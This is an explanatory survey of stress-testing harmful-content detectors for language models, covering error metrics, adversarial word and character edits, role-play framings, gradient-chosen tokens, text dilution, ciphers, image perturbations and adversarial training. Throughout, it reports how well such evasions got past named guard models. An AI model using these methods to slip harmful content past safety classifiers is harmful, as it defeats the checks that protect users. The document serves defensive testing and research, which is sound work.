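# Stress-testing harmful-content detectors for language models with adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

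## What harmful-content detectors do and how their errors are counted

A harmful-content detector is a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. Many papers call it a guardrail, a guard model or a safety classifier. Developers add detectors to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to block dangerous requests or cut off dangerous answers. Detectors supplement the training that teaches a language model to refuse, because that training is not robust enough by itself. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) turned to detectors at Google DeepMind for this reason in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

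Policies differ on what counts as harmful. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 372 studies, sorts harmful text into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and biased content. Detectors for language models usually cover more. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists violence, illegal acts, self-harm, leaks of personal data and copyright violation among the categories for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard detectors. These detectors can also label text "controversial" if one application would block it and another would allow it. Whether a detector has made an error depends on the policy it applies, so two detectors can disagree about a request and both be correct under their own policies.

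### Before and after the model

A prompt detector reads what the user sends before the language model writes anything, while a reply detector reads what the model writes, usually with the prompt as context. Most commercial deployments now have both, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a reply detector from the start-up Astroware AI. Rejecting a harmful prompt saves the computation needed to write an answer. The reply detector catches harm that the prompt does not reveal, such as when the answer to an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity gives a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

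The prompt check matters more for AI agents, which run code and operate other software on a user's behalf. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) makes it the main defence because an agent's actions may be impossible to undo. The reply check is kept for threats that enter later, through tool outputs or retrieved documents.

Prompt detectors and reply detectors also measure different things. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge the 41,944 usable replies. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious in their source datasets, but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven. Part of the gap arises because two of the four datasets use "malicious" to mean prompt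 injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), which may not ask for anything dangerous. Even so, a prompt detector that correctly flags a harmful request will often block one that the model would have refused anyway.

A reply detector can wait for the complete answer or score the answer as it appears. If it waits, the user either sits through a delay or sees the harmful text before the detector has judged it. Streaming detectors, which score as the model writes, avoid this but can make two further errors that Lenin and colleagues describe. They can stop an answer that looked bad at the start but would have stayed safe, or stop an answer after the user has already read the harmful part.

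Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate prompt and reply detectors with one "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt as the reply is generated. Testers who tried to break the two systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate detectors and 2 in 226,000 against the combined one. The combined detector's rate was roughly half as high, though two vulnerabilities are very few to calculate a rate from. It also cost about 50% more to run.

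### Three common designs

The smallest detectors pair a text encoder with a classification layer. The encoder is a neural network that reads the whole text at once, in both directions, and turns it into lists of numbers. The classification layer converts those numbers into a probability for each label. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built an encoder detector for both prompts and replies with 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. By the developers' own measurements, its F1 score (explained below) on five sets of test prompts came within 1.7 points of the best of six detectors with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and it processed up to 16 times as many texts in the same time. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders suit this task because a detector has to read the whole text but doesn't need to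 write any. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) applies compact encoders to prompts, and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a prompt detector that also marks the words that justify its label.

Other developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on examples) to write out a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, receives the policy, the categories and the conversation as instructions and writes a safety label and a category. The Qwen Team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples. Software then has to turn the written answer into a decision, and *DARWIN* (2026) lists the rules for six prompt detectors. For Meta's Llama Guard 3, the program looks for the word "safe" or "unsafe". For Google's ShieldGemma, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Written verdicts are slow because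 the model produces them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but some of these detectors let the operator supply a new policy in plain language.

Several recent detectors use a language model without having it write out a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 add a classification layer to the model that outputs a probability of harm at every token of a reply. The SingGuard Team's detector can either write out its reasoning for later audits or use classification layers that return a result in about 50 milliseconds.

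A probe is a small classifier that reads the main language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes at each layer while processing a prompt, so it needs no separate model. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, adds the products into one number per token, and averages those numbers over the prompt. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little time. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports about 4 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 90 for separate detectors of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

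In a very long prompt, averaging hides a harmful passage among the harmless ones. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues placed inside long prompts, while a probe that took the highest score over any window of ten tokens missed 3%. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on prompts to Gemini.

Developers also combine these designs in cascades. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a full language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic ran a cascade alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger detector, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

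### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Streaming detectors need a slightly more complex rule because they produce a score at every token. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply when one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose these thresholds to catch both harmful answers of two or three words and replies that drift slowly into harm.

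Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the text was harmful and whether the detector flagged it. The usual measures are all built from counts of those outcomes:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). It comes out low if either of them is low.
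- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all thresholds at once. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and measures the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful texts in the test set.

Recall is calculated only from harmful text and the false positive rate only from harmless text, so the share of traffic that is harmful does not affect either. It heavily affects precision. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and use a prompt detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

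| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The detector catches 950 harmful prompts, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is 8.7%, because 950 of its 10,940 flags are correct, and its F1 is 0.16. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is still 99.0%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. On a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97.

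Some published test sets are much closer to the second case. The SingGuard Team's prompt benchmark has 29,474 harmful samples and 33,957 harmless ones. In the test data of Mishra and colleagues, only 3.56% of the exchanges are harmful. Llama Guard 3, given only the prompts from that data, had a recall of 0.731 and a precision of 0.052. The rarity of harmful exchanges explains only part of the low precision, because the labels described the reply and the detector was given only the request. After fine-tuning, and when also given the reply, it reached a precision of 0.749, a recall of 0.876 and an AUPRC of 0.885.

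Developers therefore have reason to aim for very low false positive rates. In the example above, a rate of 0.1% would raise precision from 8.7% to 49%. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They gave much less weight to false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions, where they considered an occasional mistake acceptable.

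An F1 score can also depend on a policy choice that the score alone doesn't show. The largest Qwen3Guard-Gen model scores 82.8 out of 100 on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, if "controversial" counts as harmless, and 68.9 if it counts as harmful. On Aegis, another prompt set, it scores 76.0 if "controversial" counts as harmless and 91.4 if it counts as harmful. The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better setting for each test set. An operator has to pick a setting before seeing the traffic, so the average somewhat overstates the performance they can expect.

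### Inputs that an adversary chooses

These measures are averages over a test set, and they predict performance on texts that resemble it. Someone who wants a harmful answer has no reason to send a typical prompt and can reword the request until a version gets through. A detector with 95% recall misses one harmful prompt in twenty. If every rewording had that same chance of getting through independently, the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds would be 64%, and a person who learns from each failure should do better.

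An average error rate can hide large differences between types of input, as tests of prompt detectors at Google DeepMind show. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they instructed to act as a detector, each missed 8.58% of plainly worded cyber-attack requests. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the requests as narratives and used an automated check to confirm that the resulting exchanges were still harmful. The probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. The probe's false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts did not reveal this weakness.

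Unusual harmless inputs can also make a detector miss more harmful ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares prompt detectors at thresholds that allow 1% false positives. ShieldGemma's recall was between 0.80 and 0.95 when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.31 when they came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound risky, because the threshold had to be much higher to let them through. WildGuard's recall stayed at or above 0.975 throughout, so the weakness is specific to certain detectors and testers have to check each one for it.

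Detectors that check replies also make systematic errors. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It labelled both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs because it had learned to judge the prompt and ignore the reply. Almost 98% of the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first token, so training rarely required it to use the rest of the reply.

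In a stress test, testers deliberately look for such inputs. Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, distinguishes an ordinary test set, which mirrors what a product will meet in use, from an adversarial one, which gathers the inputs most likely to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input made so that the detector mislabels it while its true label stays the same. Many testers search for one by altering a text they know is harmful. Red teaming is the broader practice of trying to make a system fail, by hand or with a program, so that its developers can fix the failure. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of models trained against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator is trained to tell them from real data. Some researchers have adapted this setup for stress tests by training a generator to produce inputs the detector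 gets wrong.

Stress-testing runs in a cycle of four steps, whether people or programs produce the inputs. Testers probe the detector for mistakes. They label what they find, since rewording may have made a harmful request harmless, in which case the detector was right to let it pass. Developers retrain the detector on the confirmed mistakes with their correct labels, a step known as adversarial training. Then they retest it on fresh attacks and on ordinary traffic, because a detector can learn to block the new attacks by flagging far more inputs of every kind, including harmless ones.

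HaloGuard 2.0 went through one such round before its release. Lenin and colleagues found that the detector judged replies by their prompts, so they built 106,043 new training replies around its failures, retrained it, and averaged the weights of the old and new versions. Average F1 on six reply benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The company says it now attacks the prompt and reply detectors together every week and traces each successful attack to the detector that should have stopped it.

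## Testing a detector with altered versions of known harmful text

A tester who makes adversarial examples by editing text that people have already labelled knows the correct label of each new version, provided the edits have not changed which label is correct.

### The search problem

Let f(x) be the label that a detector gives to a text x, and let y be the correct label under the detector's policy. The tester begins with a text that the detector gets right, so f(x) = y, and searches for an altered text x′ that meets three conditions:

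- The detector mislabels it, so f(x′) ≠ y.
- Its correct label is still y (label preservation).
- It is fluent enough that a person could plausibly have written it.

Testers check the first condition by running the detector. The other two depend on meaning, which no program measures exactly, so testers instead use rules that a program can check. An altered text that passes those rules but is no longer harmful is an invalid test case.

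In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested toxicity detectors, which flag insults, threats and hate speech in online comments. They divide the search into four parts: permitted edits, constraints, a goal and a search method. Their permitted edits replaced words with near-synonyms or changed characters in ways that a reader could easily undo.

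The constraints discard edits that change the text too much. Bespalov and colleagues let the search change at most 10% of the words and required each replacement to be the same part of speech. The original and altered texts also had to score at least 0.84 for similarity of meaning, as measured by a separate neural network. The goal determines when an attack has succeeded. If a detector has a single harmful label, the altered text only has to avoid that label. If the detector can assign several at once, such as "insult" and "threat", the text has to avoid all the harmful labels, because any one of them is enough to block the comment.

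The search method determines which edits to test, since there are too many to test them all. If each word in a 200-word comment has 20 possible replacements, there are more than 10^53 versions in which exactly 20 words differ. A greedy search avoids testing most of them. It hides each word in turn, records how much the detector's score changes, and then replaces the most influential words one at a time until the label changes or the search reaches a limit. It can miss edits that work only in combination. Beam search misses fewer of these because it keeps several partly altered versions at once, but it queries the detector far more often.

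### Why image methods do not carry over to words

An image is a grid of numbers, and testers can change each one by a tiny amount. If they know a classifier's weights, they can compute its gradient, which gives the direction of change that raises the wrong label's score fastest. They take a small step in that direction, recompute the gradient and repeat, trimming any change that exceeds a fixed limit. Every intermediate result is a valid image, and if the limit is low enough, it looks the same as the original to a person. Testers therefore need little extra work to ensure that the original label still applies.

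A language model also turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the tester can compute a gradient for it. But a small step away from the embedding of "fool" produces a list of numbers that matches no word. The tester has to jump to a real word, and the gradient predicts the effect of small steps much better than that of jumps. Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

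Gradients can still indicate which words matter most or which replacements look promising. The tester then checks by running the detector on real text.

### What the tester can see

A tester with full access to a detector's weights can compute gradients. Developers have this access to their own detectors, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight one. A tester who sees only scores can still run the greedy search, because the score falls when an edit helps, even if the label doesn't change. Bespalov and colleagues succeeded about 99% of the time with either kind of access on a detector of toxic Wikipedia comments. Knowing the weights mainly reduced the number of queries, from an average of 48 to 27 when they used gradients to rank the words.

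A tester who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged" cannot tell a useless edit from one that nearly worked, and so has to try many complete versions. Some testers do not query the detector while preparing the test. They build a substitute detector from public data, use it to find alterations that should work, and try them on the real detector once.

These levels of access suit different purposes. A test that uses only the detector's scores or verdicts estimates what an outsider could do. A developer who wants to find as many errors as possible has no reason to test without the weights.

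### A worked example

A hypothetical insult detector adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and flags the sentence if the total is above 2.0. At first, "you" has a weight of 0.2, "silly" 0.8 and "fool" 1.5. "Nitwit" has a weight of only 0.1 because it was rare in the training data. All other words have a weight of zero.

"You are a silly fool" scores 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.5, so the detector flags it. The tester replaces "fool" with "nitwit". The sentence is still an insult, but its score falls to 1.1 and the detector no longer flags it.

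The developer retrains the detector by adding 0.3 to the weight of every word in an insult it misses and subtracting 0.3 from the weight of every word in a harmless sentence it flags. The first update, on the missed insult, also makes the detector flag "You are wearing a silly hat", so the second update uses that sentence. The detector then misses the insult again, so a third update is needed.

| | Original | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 |
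|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "you" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Weight of "are" and of "a" | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Weight of "silly" | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Weight of "fool" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Weight of "nitwit" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Weight of "wearing" and of "hat" | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score of "You are a silly fool" | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Score of "You are a silly nitwit" | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
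| Score of "You are wearing a silly hat" | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The detector now labels all three sentences correctly, but it has learned little about insults in general. "You are a silly dimwit" scores 2.2, and the detector catches it only because "you", "are" and "a" now count towards harm. "You are a silly dear" also scores 2.2, so the detector flags an affectionate remark, and no threshold can separate them.

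### Early tests on toxicity detectors

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, used a word-count classifier much like this one as their substitute. They assumed that a person trying to get past a comment filter can't see its weights or scores. They trained the classifier on 1.8 million public comments and took the 50,000 words most strongly linked to toxicity. They then disguised those words in the test comments with small changes to the characters, and added repeated stretches of harmless text to dilute the rest. Dilution can succeed because harmless words can have negative weights, as "hat" does in the worked example, where mentioning hats lowers the score of an insult.

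None of the four detectors the researchers tested performed well on the altered text. On Wikipedia comments, recall fell from 0.82 to 0.34 for a word-count model and from 0.91 to about 0.60 for one built on BERT, a widely used text encoder. Disguised words caused most of the drop. The BERT detector's recall was 0.61 when the researchers only disguised words and 0.88 when they only added harmless text. Ten people rated original or altered versions of 200 comments, and the researchers found no statistically significant drop in perceived toxicity. This is evidence that the alterations preserved the comments' labels, although a sample of this size could miss a modest drop.

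Bespalov and colleagues searched for a separate set of edits for each text and succeeded far more often. They attacked only toxic texts that the detector had flagged. The greedy search got 99% of these texts past each of two detectors of toxic Wikipedia comments while changing about 7% of the words. It got 72% past a detector of offensive tweets.

The tweet detector's apparent advantage came partly from the search method. Beam search raised the attack success rate from 72% to 90%, using about nine times as many queries. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the detector is robust or that the tester searched badly. Some of the successes may also be invalid, because in examples that Bespalov and colleagues printed, one source of replacement words turned insults into harmless nouns.

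Both groups then tried adversarial training. It recovered much of the lost performance, at some cost on ordinary text in several cases.

### Fifteen prompt detectors

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applied the idea to detectors for language models in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 15 detectors: 13 open-weight guard models and two versions of Mistral 7B, a general language model, each with a different set of instructions. They gave every detector 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, first as written and then altered.

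Some alterations changed only the form of the request, through typos, disguised key words, ciphers or euphemisms. The researchers wrote the euphemistic versions by hand because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. Other alterations added material designed to mislead, such as role-play framings collected from online forums or a few tokens chosen using the detector's gradients.

Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded of the group, missed 1% of the harmful prompts as written. It missed 20% when the tester could pick the most effective kind of typo for each prompt, and 32% when the prompts were reworded with euphemisms. With a single added token, it missed 54%, compared with an average of 44.5% across all 15 detectors. With four added tokens, every detector missed at least 81%.

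The role-play framings show in practice how repeated tries can get past a detector with a low miss rate. Bassani and Sanchez put each of 100 harmful prompts into 84 different framings. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting texts, but it missed every prompt in at least one framing. Eight other detectors also missed every prompt in at least one framing.

IBM's four Granite Guardian models were the most robust to changes of form. They missed at most 5% of the prompts with typos and 7% of those with disguised key words, even when the tester chose the most effective version. The results on harmless prompts explain much of this robustness. The table gives the shares of harmful and harmless prompts, in that order, flagged by one of these models and two other detectors.

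| Version of the prompts | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 99% / 1% | 99% / 0% | 72% / 0% |
| Key words with a mistyped letter | 99% / 27% | 87% / 2% | 57% / 0% |
| Key words with lookalike characters | 100% / 92% | 90% / 21% | 59% / 3% |

Granite Guardian flagged nearly everything with lookalike characters, whether or not it was harmful. The gap between its flagging rates for harmful and harmless text was 8 percentage points, compared with 69 for Llama Guard and 56 for ShieldGemma. Granite Guardian looked the most robust of the three, but it was the worst at telling harmful text from harmless text on these prompts. Blocking odd spelling might suit a service where it is rare, but it would be a poor choice for one whose users type in a hurry or in a second language.

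The results on euphemisms are better evidence of Granite Guardian's ability, because euphemisms contain no odd spelling. Its four models missed 3% to 9% of these prompts, while the other detectors missed 21% to 51%. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that better training may explain the difference. They did not test harmless prompts rewritten in the same indirect style, so a general tendency to flag indirect language could also have contributed.

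Memorised attacks explain another part of the result. According to their developers, only Granite Guardian and MD-Judge had seen adversarial attacks in training. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts inside a known template built on nested fictional scenes, but three of them also flagged nearly every harmless prompt in the same template. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the four models missed between 29% and 98% of the harmful prompts if the tester chose the most effective scene, apparently because they had learned to recognise the template's wording.

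Ciphers produced a more extreme failure. Some detectors flagged every encoded prompt and others flagged none, so their verdicts did not depend on the content. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *0%, 45%, or 99%* when harmful requests were sent as pictures of text. WildGuard, a text-only prompt detector, flagged all 100 requests when they were written as ordinary text but none when they were sent as pictures, because it never received the pictures.

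The same researchers also show how a test can make a detector look better than it is. WildGuard flagged 28 to 30 of 100 encoded requests, but 98 when the test software gave it the original, unencoded requests, which a deployed detector would never receive. Testers also have to count the detector's blocks separately from the language model's refusals. In one test on pictures, a system with a text-only detector refused 91 of 100 requests, but all 91 refusals came from the language model.

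Bassani and Sanchez warn that good results on their test do not prove a detector is robust. Their 100 harmful prompts were blatant and in English, so a detector that passes could still fail on subtler requests. Failures are stronger evidence, because a detector that misses a blatant request with one typo has an obvious weakness. However, a miss does not show that a language model would have answered the altered request.

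### Altered replies

Fewer researchers have altered the input to reply detectors. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase replies and checked whether six reply detectors changed their verdicts. This test needs no human labels, because if two texts mean the same thing but get opposite verdicts, one verdict must be wrong. Among replies that a detector had confidently labelled unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies changed label.

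Some of the "unsafe" verdicts may have been wrong, so the large difference between those figures does not mean that harmful replies often escape detection. In one example, a detector rated one polite refusal 0.98 for safety and another 0.41. Some of the pairs may also not have been equivalent, because one small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that their meaning was unchanged.

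In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model restyle 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories, and then asked people to label the new versions. The new labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases. Bullet points made little difference to the detectors' results. On the story versions, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful replies, up from 12% on the originals, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before, but it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless replies, up from 12%.

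Adding harmless text around the harmful part had a much larger effect on some detectors. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original replies, missed every harmful reply after this change. Llama Guard 3 missed 28% and HarmBench's classifier still missed only 12%, so accuracy on the original replies did not predict which detector would withstand the change.

### Harmless text altered until it is flagged

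A tester can also start with a harmless text and search for a version that is still harmless but that the detector flags. These false alarms block legitimate requests, and an attacker could cause them deliberately to make a service unusable. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that adding about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text could make Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of ordinary requests.

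*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extended this to images. It tested four multimodal guard models, which are prompt detectors that read a picture together with the user's text. In its scenario, an attacker posts slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes online, and other people upload them with normal requests. The attacker knows the detector's weights but not what those people will write.

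The researchers used the gradient method described above and changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255. On pictures from one of their two collections, 76% to 86% of attempts made the detector raise a false alarm with realistic requests that they had not used while altering the images. The success rate was 95% to 99% with requests they had used. A test that reuses the requests from the alteration stage will therefore overstate how well the attack works on new ones.

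The attack depended on full access to the target detector. Images altered to fool one detector fooled the other three less than 4% of the time, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the detectors encode images. An operator whose detector has secret weights and its own image encoder is much less exposed to this method than one who runs a public model unchanged. Simple image processing helped only a little. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, with a limit of 8 steps, smoothing the image reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 61%, and compressing it reduced the rate to 71%.

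Almost none of the unaltered pictures caused false alarms, but this is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because the researchers had kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe and had replaced any request that triggered a false alarm. Unaltered harmless text can cause many false alarms. In the tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, WildGuard flagged 13 of 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 78 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 1 and 10, respectively.

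A stress test therefore needs some harmless texts that sound risky as written and others that have been altered in the same ways as the harmful ones.

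## Test cases written by people and by language models

Edits to a known harmful text keep its topic and most of its wording. A tester who only alters insults will get more insults, and won't discover that the detector misses veiled threats. A person or a language model writing a new text can choose a topic missing from the detector's training data, or hint at something harmful without using any word that the detector associates with harm. The harm can also depend on context. "He never got up again" may describe a man who died or one who stopped getting up early, depending on the sentence before it.

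Someone has to read each new text and decide whether it is harmful, because there is no original text whose label it can take. This labeling causes much of the difficulty in the experiments that follow.

### Redwood Research's injury detector

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked and retrained a reply detector over several months. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The detector had to block the new sentence if it described or implied a new injury to a person or animal, or made an existing one worse. The researchers chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them but no simple rule defines them. They hoped to build a detector that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

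The detector was an encoder with 304 million parameters. Its first training set had 166,210 passages of fan fiction, each followed by a machine-written sentence. Contractors had labelled about 10% of them as injurious.

Ziegler and colleagues then set a very low threshold. A false alarm does little harm here, because the language model can write another sentence whenever the detector rejects one. The researchers asked contractors to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and picked the lowest threshold at which the filtered ones were still about as good. For the first detector, this was a score of 0.0017 on a 0-to-1 scale. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless sentences, which gives a precision of about 9% on ordinary stories. A prompt detector could not use such a low threshold, because it cannot replace a user's harmless request.

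The researchers attacked the detector in three ways and added the results to its training data each time:

- Contractors wrote stories by hand on a web page that showed the detector's score. They could submit a story if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the handwritten attacks. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the detector let through.
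- Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of a writing tool, which produced another 4,904 examples.

The tool used gradients to highlight the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor checked that the story still made sense and still contained an injury. In one resulting story, a fighter aims at her opponent's left leg. In the next sentence, the opponent glares at his trouser leg as the cloth darkens from inside, and congratulates her. Neither blood nor a wound appears in the text, so the detector has to connect the two sentences to recognize the injury.

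Other contractors labelled every submission and often disagreed with the writer. They judged only 46% of the handwritten attacks and 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious. The figure for paraphrases was probably lower because a paraphrase that no longer describes an injury is more likely to get past the detector.

To measure progress, Ziegler and colleagues timed how long contractors needed, on average, to find one confirmed failure.

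| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detector before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Detector after all three attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining roughly doubled the time the work took, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes). The tool made contractors about one and a half times as fast. In an earlier version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported a tenfold gain from an informal trial with one contractor.

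The final detector also withstood most of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier detectors. Attacks written against the final detector worked nearly as often on the earlier ones, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that retraining had not removed.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 new passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the detector missed two of them before adversarial training and two afterwards. The strict threshold had already prevented almost all misses. Filtering with the first detector cut the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to about 0.003%, according to the estimate in the earlier version. The estimate for the final detector was 0.002%, but the difference is based on too few misses to be meaningful.

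A stress test needs a deliberate search because failures are rare in random text. The Redwood team estimated that finding one failure of the first detector by labelling random sentences would take about 30,000 sentences and cost $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one for about $8. Most of the saving came from the deliberate search rather than the tool, since a contractor without the tool needed only seven more minutes.

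### The team's later reassessment

The Redwood team later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. The detector still had clear failures. Using the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence that plainly describes a character's violent death. The detector gave it a score of 0.001, below the threshold.

The detector had also learned little from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites kept out of training as harmless, although most of them contained injuries. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from so few examples.

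The researchers also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the detector recognising the style of these particular attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. They had little reason to change it, because the researchers updated the detector only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. The researchers had also told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury barely noticeable. The detector was therefore trained mostly on borderline cases and on few of the blatant failures that mattered most.

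The team did not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training fails, because a larger detector, more frequent updates or better instructions might have changed the result. The search time did double, but for attacks much like those in the training data.

### A model that imitates human attackers

Hiring people to write attacks is expensive, so developers rarely have as many human-written attacks as they would like. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on existing attacks and used it to generate similar ones. They then retrained a classifier on the new examples and tested it on later human attacks that were not in either model's training data.

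Their hate-speech data came from a public project in which people attacked a hate-speech detector over several rounds, with retraining between rounds. Each round produced about 10,000 examples. The researchers also used a reasoning task, in which a classifier decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. This task is unrelated to harmful content, but it gave the clearest results.

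Direct imitation, the simpler of the two methods, splits each human-written attack into two parts and trains the generator to write the second part, given the first part and the correct label. The first part is the first half of the text for hate speech, and the passage for the reasoning task, which the human attackers had left unchanged.

The second method, which Sinha and colleagues call "imitation + controlled exploration", adds a small classifier that uses the generator's activations to estimate whether the text so far fits the intended label. After each token, the program adjusts the generator slightly to make the intended label more likely while keeping the text close to the human original. In practice, the method mostly recombines phrases from past attacks.

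The table shows results on two later rounds of human attacks. The hate-speech figures are areas under a curve that covers all thresholds, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning figures are accuracies.

| Training data | Hate speech, next round | Hate speech, round after | Reasoning, next round | Reasoning, round after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks only | 0.78 | 0.77 | 32.5% | 29.4% |
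| With direct imitation | 0.77 | 0.76 | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| With controlled exploration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| With synonym replacement | 0.77 | 0.76 | 27.9% | 30.3% |

Both imitation methods clearly helped on the reasoning task. Examples made by replacing words with synonyms did not, and examples from a GAN for text lowered accuracy on the next round to 29.5%. For hate speech, the best method gained only 0.02 on each later round, which is about the standard error over three runs, so the gain may be due to chance. The larger reported improvement, from 0.76 to 0.84, was on attacks from the round that the generator had imitated.

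Imitation also needs a fair number of human attacks to start from. When the researchers gave the direct-imitation generator only 100 attacks from the reasoning task, accuracy fell on both later rounds. With about 1,000, accuracy rose by 4 and 7 percentage points.

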